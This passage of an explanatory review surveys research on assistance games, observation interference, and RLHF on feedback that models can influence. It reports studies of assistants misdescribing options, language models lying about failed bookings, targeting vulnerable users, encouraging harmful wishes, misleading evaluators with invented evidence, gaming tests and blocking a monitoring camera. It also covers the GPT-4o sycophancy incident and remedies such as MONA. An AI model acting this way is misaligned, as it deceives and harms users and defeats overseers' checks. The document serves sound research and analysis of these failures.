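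One commenter on the post suggests that the game's description of the world is too limited. Both players see the whole state, so the state can't include the human's mind, which the robot can't see but might affect. Another commenter asks whether this matters much, since we can hardly expect an AI to know what people want if they can't work it out themselves. That is a reasonable reply when someone is undecided, but not when they had a clear preference until the assistant changed it.

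More ordinary errors in the human model also matter. In simulations for *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that inferred a person's biases and allowed for them did better than one that didn't. Chan, first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the project began because it seemed "very weird" to assume that people know their own reward functions. In a follow-up, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan says one of the paper's main contributions is the result that an assistant should model how a person learns her preferences. Modelling this learning makes the planning problem much larger, because the assistant has to track what she might believe about her reward as well as what the reward might be.

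### When a well-meaning assistant hides information

An assistant with the right goal and the right model of the human may still have a reason to hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the state. It defines an action as interfering with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her more information.

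They begin with a case where the assistant has no such reason. It is about to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does better to skip it and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she can see whether the installation succeeded and run the experiment only if it did, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas RLHF could train an agent to hide them.

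Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never has to interfere if the human plays optimally. But if the assistant knows something the human doesn't, interfering can help her. Suppose she lists the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If two of six versions are compatible, this raises her chance of picking a compatible one from one in three to certainty.

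Each removal makes the list less complete, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that at least one optimal pair of policies always avoids interference in this broader sense. They don't call interference deception, because they show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes. Real users rarely know the policy that well.

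### Misreporting options to learn a preference

In another example, a user has to choose which of two computers in a cluster will run a job. Some computers are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs). She cares a lot about this difference and only a little about whether a CPU comes from Intel or AMD. The assistant doesn't know her preferences, and will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

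Suppose both of today's computers are CPU machines, one from each maker. If the assistant lists them accurately, she picks her preferred maker, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference it will need later. It can instead falsely describe one of them as a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers. Emmons and colleagues score today's choice 1 if she gets her preferred maker, and the later choice 10 if the assistant picks the right type. If her possible preferences are equally likely, the expected scores are as follows.

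| | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate list | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False list | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Accurate list, and she states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Here the assistant distorts the user's evidence about the computers to improve its own evidence about θ. This is consistent with the argument that it gains nothing by distorting its own evidence about θ. If the only goal is to infer reward, the false list is a good experiment. But a user who believes the list will be mistaken about what her job is running on, and half the time she gets the maker she likes less.

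She could avoid this without talking to the assistant if they had agreed on a code, such as choosing the first computer to mean that she prefers GPUs. But she would have to ignore her own preference between today's two computers, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies either includes this kind of unnatural behaviour by the human or has the assistant interfere. In their version of the problem, the assistant has so many decisions to make that asking her before each one would be a nuisance.

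### When less information leads to better choices

The assistant may also hide information because the human makes mistakes. Suppose a user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values the better setting at 4, the average.

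If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, her expected utility is

- with the manual, ½·7·sigmoid(7) + ½·1·sigmoid(1) ≈ 3.86
- with the summary, 4·sigmoid(4) ≈ 3.93.

After reading the manual, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and almost never when it is 7. With the summary, she always sees a difference of 4 and picks the worse setting less than 2% of the time. An assistant designed to get the best result for her therefore shows her the summary.

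Emmons and colleagues explain the example partly by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula has no term for length. The effect comes from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The effect also depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual is better (3.71 against 3.52), so an assistant that overestimated how rational she is would hide information she could have used.

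### Which communication channels help

Emmons and colleagues also ask when a way to send messages would remove the need to interfere.

| Why the assistant interferes | Example | Channel that removes the need |
|---|---|---|
| It knows something the human doesn't | Hides incompatible versions | From the assistant to the human |
| Her ordinary choices don't reveal a preference it needs | Misdescribes a computer | In both directions |
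| She makes fewer mistakes with less information | Shows only the summary | None |

In the computer example, a channel from the assistant to the user isn't enough, because the user has the information that the assistant lacks. With channels in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which she chooses naturally and the assistant never interferes. In the manual example, messages don't help because neither player has private information to share. The results about channels assume that sending messages takes no time or effort and that both sides understand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text.

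They simulated the trade-off with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human can see the first number for every product, and the assistant can see the second for some. The assistant can hide products, and the human then chooses among the rest based on the numbers she sees. When she chose almost at random and the assistant could see the second number for two products, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. By direct calculation, the chosen product is then worth about 1.21 on average, compared with 1 if the assistant hides nothing.

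If she always picks the product that looks best to her, the average reward in the simulation is about 1.35 when the assistant hides one product, 1.33 when it hides none and 1.21 when it hides four. The assistant therefore gains very little by hiding one product and can lose much more by hiding too many. When it has no private information, every additional hidden product lowers the average reward.

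### When preferences can depend on past play

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change every round, whereas the games discussed so far keep it fixed. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The preferences can follow any sequence that is fixed before the game begins.

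They measure success by assistance regret, the difference between what the players earn and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. The number of possible pairs grows exponentially, but they find efficient learning algorithms for both players that eventually earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward. The total shortfall below this level over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new policies, the total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T.

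The 63% figure comes from the difficulty of choosing what each human action should mean. The assistant gives one response to each action, and each response suits only some preferences. Choosing a few responses that together suit as many preferences as possible is a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

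Their assistant also sees the reward it earns each round. The assistant in the original game doesn't, and real assistants don't see a person's true reward either. If a designer used the person's ratings instead, the guarantee would apply to the ratings rather than to the true reward.

The result changes if preferences can depend on earlier play. Consider a game with N preferences, where the human has only N − 1 signals and the players score 1 if the assistant names her current preference. An adversary who has seen all the earlier rounds chooses the next preference. Whatever the players do, their regret is at least

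(N − 2)/(2N) per round on average.

With N = 4, the human has three signals for four preferences. In hindsight, a pair of policies could have assigned a signal to each of the three most common preferences and ignored the rarest, which makes up at most a quarter of the rounds. This pair would have averaged at least 3/4 per round.

The adversary can limit the actual players to a success rate of 1/2. Suppose the assistant names each of three preferences correctly more than half the time. Each must then have its own signal, which the assistant interprets as that preference more than half the time. That uses all three signals, so the assistant names the fourth preference correctly at most half the time. The adversary chooses that preference. The regret is therefore at least 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 per round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds.

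This argument rules out the weaker guarantee when there are five or more preferences, but not when there are four. At N = 5, 63% of 4/5 is about 0.506, slightly more than the 1/2 that the players can earn. At N = 4, 63% of 3/4 is only about 0.47.

This adversary is a worst case, not a model of ordinary persuasion. It picks whichever preference the players are least prepared for, while a system that persuades people would tend to move them towards preferences it can satisfy. In this game, an assistant that could make the human want the same thing every round could name that thing every time and have no regret. Assistance regret compares policies on the preferences that actually occurred, so it leaves out any harm from changing them. Converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist would count as a success under assistance regret, as it does under real-time reward.

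### An assistant that helps build houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The human sees a plan of the house and the assistant doesn't. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, the score goes up by 1, and each time they do so wrongly, it goes down by 1. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

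PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly learned to help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even with adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that with this reward, the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself.

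The paper's method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a system that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. One part of AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which house the human wants, another predicts the human's next action, and the search uses both predictions. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158.

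To simulate the human, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people. A model that approximated Boltzmann rationality was the worst at predicting people's actions, and it built houses much faster than they did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. They chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted actions nearly as well as pure imitation and built at close to human speed.

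In tests with real people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI assistant trained to imitate the expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

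This is good evidence that an assistant can work with many possible goals and with people who differ from its model of them. But the study didn't test whether assistance games prevent manipulation. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with one trained by RLHF, and the assistant had little opportunity to influence what people wanted, because each person was copying a plan that stayed on the screen.

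They suggest applying the same approach to language models. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would read the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated user would then earn nothing if the judge noticed. For programming tasks, tests that the user can't see could serve as the judge. Chan is less optimistic about the approach in general and writes that assistance games were probably too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings.

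### Which assumptions support the guarantee

In an assistance game, the assistant has no reason to distort its evidence about reward because θ is fixed before the assistant acts and the assistant's score depends on θ itself. These assumptions are part of the game's definition, so solving the game can't show that they are true of a particular person. If an assistant can change what Bob wants, its designer has to decide which of Bob's possible reward functions θ represents before the game can begin.

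Other assumptions determine whether the assistant serves the human well. Its prior has to include her actual reward function, and its model of her behaviour has to describe how she responds to the assistant, including when it manipulates her. She has to know what she wants, or the model has to include how she finds out. Even when all of this holds, the assistant may have a reason to mislead her if she sees only part of what happens and they can't communicate.

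In the Minecraft game, the program that ran the training had the plan of the house, so it could score every block by the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues propose doing the same for language models by writing down each task in advance. That should work for code with good tests, but it is harder for the goals that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to handle, because nobody knows how to write them down. If a developer scores the assistant on those goals by users' ratings, the assistant can again influence its score.

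## What happens when language models are trained on feedback they can influence?

Chatbot developers train their models on people's ratings, and two 2024 studies tested whether such training teaches a model to influence the ratings. One used simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful answers. The other measured how well real people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

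### Simulated users who approve of harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training had made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model held short conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the first model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and used the new version in the next round. The method suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot because it doesn't need comparisons between two answers.

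They tried four settings. The last column of this table gives what the learned behaviour would change if the user were a real person.

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, and even advise on how to act on it | The rating, since the user already has the wish |
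| Booking | A successful booking, though the booking tool has failed out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip | Beliefs about what happened, or about the trip |
| Advice | Advice that leads the user to a harmful action, which the simulated user then enjoys | Leave out the drawbacks of the action | Beliefs about the risks, and so what the user does |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | The rating, since the user already has the view |

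Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The method only reinforced whichever variations in the model's replies earned better ratings, and had no special way to search for new tactics. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded these behaviours, which is unrealistic for therapy talk because many people would value hearing a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in that setting into two groups. Background notes described one group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences between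 the groups' descriptions were enough for the model to target the first group even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

A developer watching average ratings would hardly notice a model that targets the 2% of users who are vulnerable. If those users disapprove of good advice and everyone else approves of it, targeting them raises approval only from 98% to 100%. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, didn't help either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

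### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

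The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to recognise this as harmful.

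In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the remaining borderline ones. Such a filter doesn't change the ratings of the examples it leaves in, so they can still teach the model which way to shift its replies to earn approval.

The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. When it encouraged a harmful wish, it nearly always wrote that doing so was good for the user. This doesn't show that the model had that motive, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

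### What simulated users can show

These experiments show what training does to a model when some of the ratings reward harm. The researchers instructed the simulated users to give those ratings, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, and argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to cause the problem. They also call the advice setting unrealistic. The rise in harmful actions in that setting measures how easily one language model persuades another that is playing a person, and people may be harder to persuade.

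None of the four settings tests whether the model changes what users want. A simulated user's wants are whatever its instructions specify, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Another experiment used conversations of up to ten turns, where manipulation might have had more time to work, but the training was unstable and the model didn't become much more harmful.

Developers already train some models on simulated human feedback. The results apply to these models without any assumption about people, because the models can exploit the simulated users directly.

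### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators and questions with known answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 experienced readers hired for this task could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

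The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. In a pilot study of the programming task, evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
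|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a change in which questions it failed.

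After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests found errors only in the pre-RLHF program.

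This is evidence that the evaluators' beliefs changed. They earned more for correct judgements, so when they approved a wrong answer, they were presumably mistaken about it. Nothing in the study suggests that what they wanted changed. They spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers as on the earlier model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors.

### Was the training realistic?

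Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this study. Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the three report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

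They then repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy. So the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text.

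They didn't repeat the human study or the training with the other reward model. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't test how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

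Human evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique does not undermine that finding. But it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, at least when the model and the reward model both have enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of the evaluator with partial information, because it can score answers only on whether they look right.

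### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

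OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

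OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added to the training. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement, a trial based on these ratings will favour a model that has learned to agree. In the same way, the shopping site's retrained model passed every test on the data it had helped to produce.

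User feedback wasn't useless, though. OpenAI lists it among the signals it was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem.

This incident is the best-documented case in which user ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in a deployed system. But OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. Its account is evidence of what users approved of, but includes no measurement of whether anyone's beliefs or wants changed.

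### Ratings of real conversations

Researchers have since compared ratings with signs of harm on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the chatbot, or let it direct a personal decision. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

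They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

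To study approval, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated.

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of a moral judgement or action that didn't fit the user's values | Much lower |

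The contrast between the last two rows fits the theory. People who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, so their ratings can't reflect the harm. The low ratings in the last row are less informative than they look, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and users who express regret are likely to give poor ratings.

The second row is evidence of changed beliefs, but it comes from transcripts alone. Nobody measured what the users believed beforehand, and many arrived with suspicions that the chatbot then confirmed. The study has no comparable evidence of changed wants. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the study doesn't record how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who seek confirmation of a conspiracy may give higher ratings whatever the reply.

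Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would also reward problematic replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the replies that scored best on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stricter selection did not change the share of problematic replies much. This reward model therefore didn't have the strong bias towards such replies that the users' ratings might suggest, but it offered little protection against them either.

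In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

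These choices needn't be mistakes, since someone who wants to feel understood and picks the chatbot that provides this has revealed a real preference. But a developer would be wrong to treat the choice as evidence of which chatbot gives the best advice. The experiment shows what people choose but doesn't test whether the conversations changed what they want.

Developers could use conversation length instead of ratings as feedback, but a chatbot may be able to influence that too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed chat logs and found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. They also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and users as well as chatbots sent the romantic messages, so some users may already have been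 attached.

Another possible check is to ask people later whether they have regrets. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment over several sessions, personalising a chatbot through a survey or a memory of past conversations didn't significantly change how much people regretted their decisions or the information they had shared. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but the experiment didn't train the chatbot to win approval. Asking about regret would also miss anyone who was misled and still holds the false belief.

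### How training amplifies agreement

The studies above do not explain why a modest preference for agreement would make a model markedly more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition under which this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider a prompt that reveals a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

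RLHF rewards a model for scoring well and penalises it for drifting from its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(τ·r), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the original model agrees with probability p, the trained model agrees with probability

p·M₁ / [p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀],

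where M₁ is the average of exp(τ·r) over the original model's agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. Training increases agreement exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀.

For example, suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, and every correction has a reward of 0. With τ = 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With τ = 2 and the same reward model, it agrees 65% of the time. If the original model had never agreed, the trained model would never agree either.

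When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong optimisation can reverse the result because it gives more weight to answers with very high rewards. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.3, and with τ = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With τ = 1, it rises to 31% because training strongly favours the few agreeing answers with a reward of 3. A small test run could therefore suggest that training reduces sycophancy when more of the same training would increase it.

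The rewards come from people's comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those comparisons, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so training reduces agreement.

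Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

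These tests show how training can magnify a bias already in the ratings. The model influences its feedback only by giving more of the answers that people, or a reward model that imitates them, already overrate. No people took part, so the tests don't measure changes in what people want or believe.

The strength of that bias depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of human preferences, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preference data therefore don't uniformly favour flattery, which fits the finding that reward models score correction higher on most prompts.

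Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. A user who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it because it looks correct, whereas an independent evaluator may know better. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier source of feedback than ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues give another reason to think so. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, but it can pick up a good deal about a user from the conversation.

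### Errors that were there before the model

Some errors in human feedback have nothing to do with the model's influence. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording.

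These are extreme cases, but inconsistency was common. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of similar items in two datasets. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs from PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, and in 36% of the pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers then looked more closely at 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM and judged that in 25 of them the annotator probably had no real preference. A learner can't recover a reward function from a rating that reflects no preference, however good its model of the annotator's behaviour is.

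Annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms wasn't random, so it wouldn't necessarily average out over more annotators. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are correct. An annotator who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering would improve reward models. Their result does show that a group's apparent preferences can depend heavily on whose answers count, even when no model is being trained to influence them.

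The programming results from Wen and colleagues help to separate the two sources of error. Before RLHF trained the model to win approval, evaluators already approved 29.6% of the wrong programs. After training, they approved 47.9%. The first figure mostly reflects how hard the task is for people who have ten minutes, and only the increase of 18.3 points is an effect of the training. Researchers who measured approval only after training would have attributed the whole 47.9% to the model.

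The two kinds of error can also combine when training teaches a model to exploit an existing weakness in people's judgement. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the paired ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. If most annotators are more lenient towards the same wording, a model trained on their ratings can learn to use that wording without becoming less harmful. If their reactions differ and cancel out, a model that treats everyone alike gains nothing by changing its wording. But a model that tells users apart, as the one trained on simulated users did, could learn which wording works on each of them.

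## Which changes to training keep feedback informative?

A developer can change training to remove the learner's incentive to influence people, or to infer people's preferences from behaviour that the learner has already influenced.

Removing the incentive to influence the human and recovering the information lost to that influence require separate changes to training. Suppose the shopping site gains nothing by promoting product A, but it has to list some product first, and a coin toss puts A there half the time. A customer who mildly prefers B picks A 27% of the time without promotion and 73% of the time with it, so 50% overall. A learner that ignores promotion will conclude that she has no preference, even though the site had no reason to influence her. If the site knows exactly how strong its promotion is, it can work out her preference, but it will still promote A if its score depends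 on what she picks.

### How far ahead the learner looks

The simplest change is to the learner's horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count towards its score. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon affects the learner's influence on the human in three ways, only two of which help.

A short horizon limits which forms of influence the learner can learn, because training can't reinforce one that takes more steps than the horizon covers. It also leaves less time for influence to increase reward. For example, a system that maximises real-time reward with a two-step horizon gains nothing by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

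The third effect is harmful, because a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harm from its influence. In an invented example, a video site earns 2 from each ordinary video while the user trusts it. Clickbait earns 3 but destroys that trust, and every later video earns 1. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait immediately and earns 12 over the first ten steps. A system that looks two steps ahead plans an ordinary video now and clickbait next, because that earns 5, while showing clickbait now earns 4. If it replans at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and earns 20 over the ten steps. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

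A designer who relies on the horizon therefore assumes that harmful influence raises reward slowly and that any resulting loss of reward comes quickly. If a site could convert users like Bob within three steps, but users took ten steps to lose trust in clickbait, no horizon would remove both the incentive to convert users and the incentive to show clickbait. Changing the horizon also does not make a click on a misleading headline good evidence that the user wanted the video.

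### Approval in place of outcomes

A learner with a very short horizon can't learn to do anything whose benefits come later, which makes it much less useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer estimates how useful the learner's action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The learner then maximises

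immediate reward + overseer's approval

for that step alone. It can still carry out long plans, but training favours only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when it passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for passing could not reinforce the earlier choice of tests, and the model kept writing useful ones. Compared with the ordinary model's programs, the MONA model's programs scored lower on self-written tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

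Another experiment used a gridworld where a camera ends the task once a box falls into a hole. The learner can block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's published data, that the learner used this trick 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, it never used the trick and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

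Those MONA results used ideal approval, calculated from the behaviour the designers wanted. Heath also tried approval that a model had learned from examples. The best version never blocked the camera either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original. Too little training may explain both the low success rate and the absence of cheating, since a learner that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to have already learned to block the camera.

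MONA's protection depends on approval not being based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a model that summarizes loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides on each loan using only the summary. In their artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively, and MONA did not. But when the experimenters based approval on the decisions that a second, frozen model made from the summary, MONA also taught the model to encode nationality.

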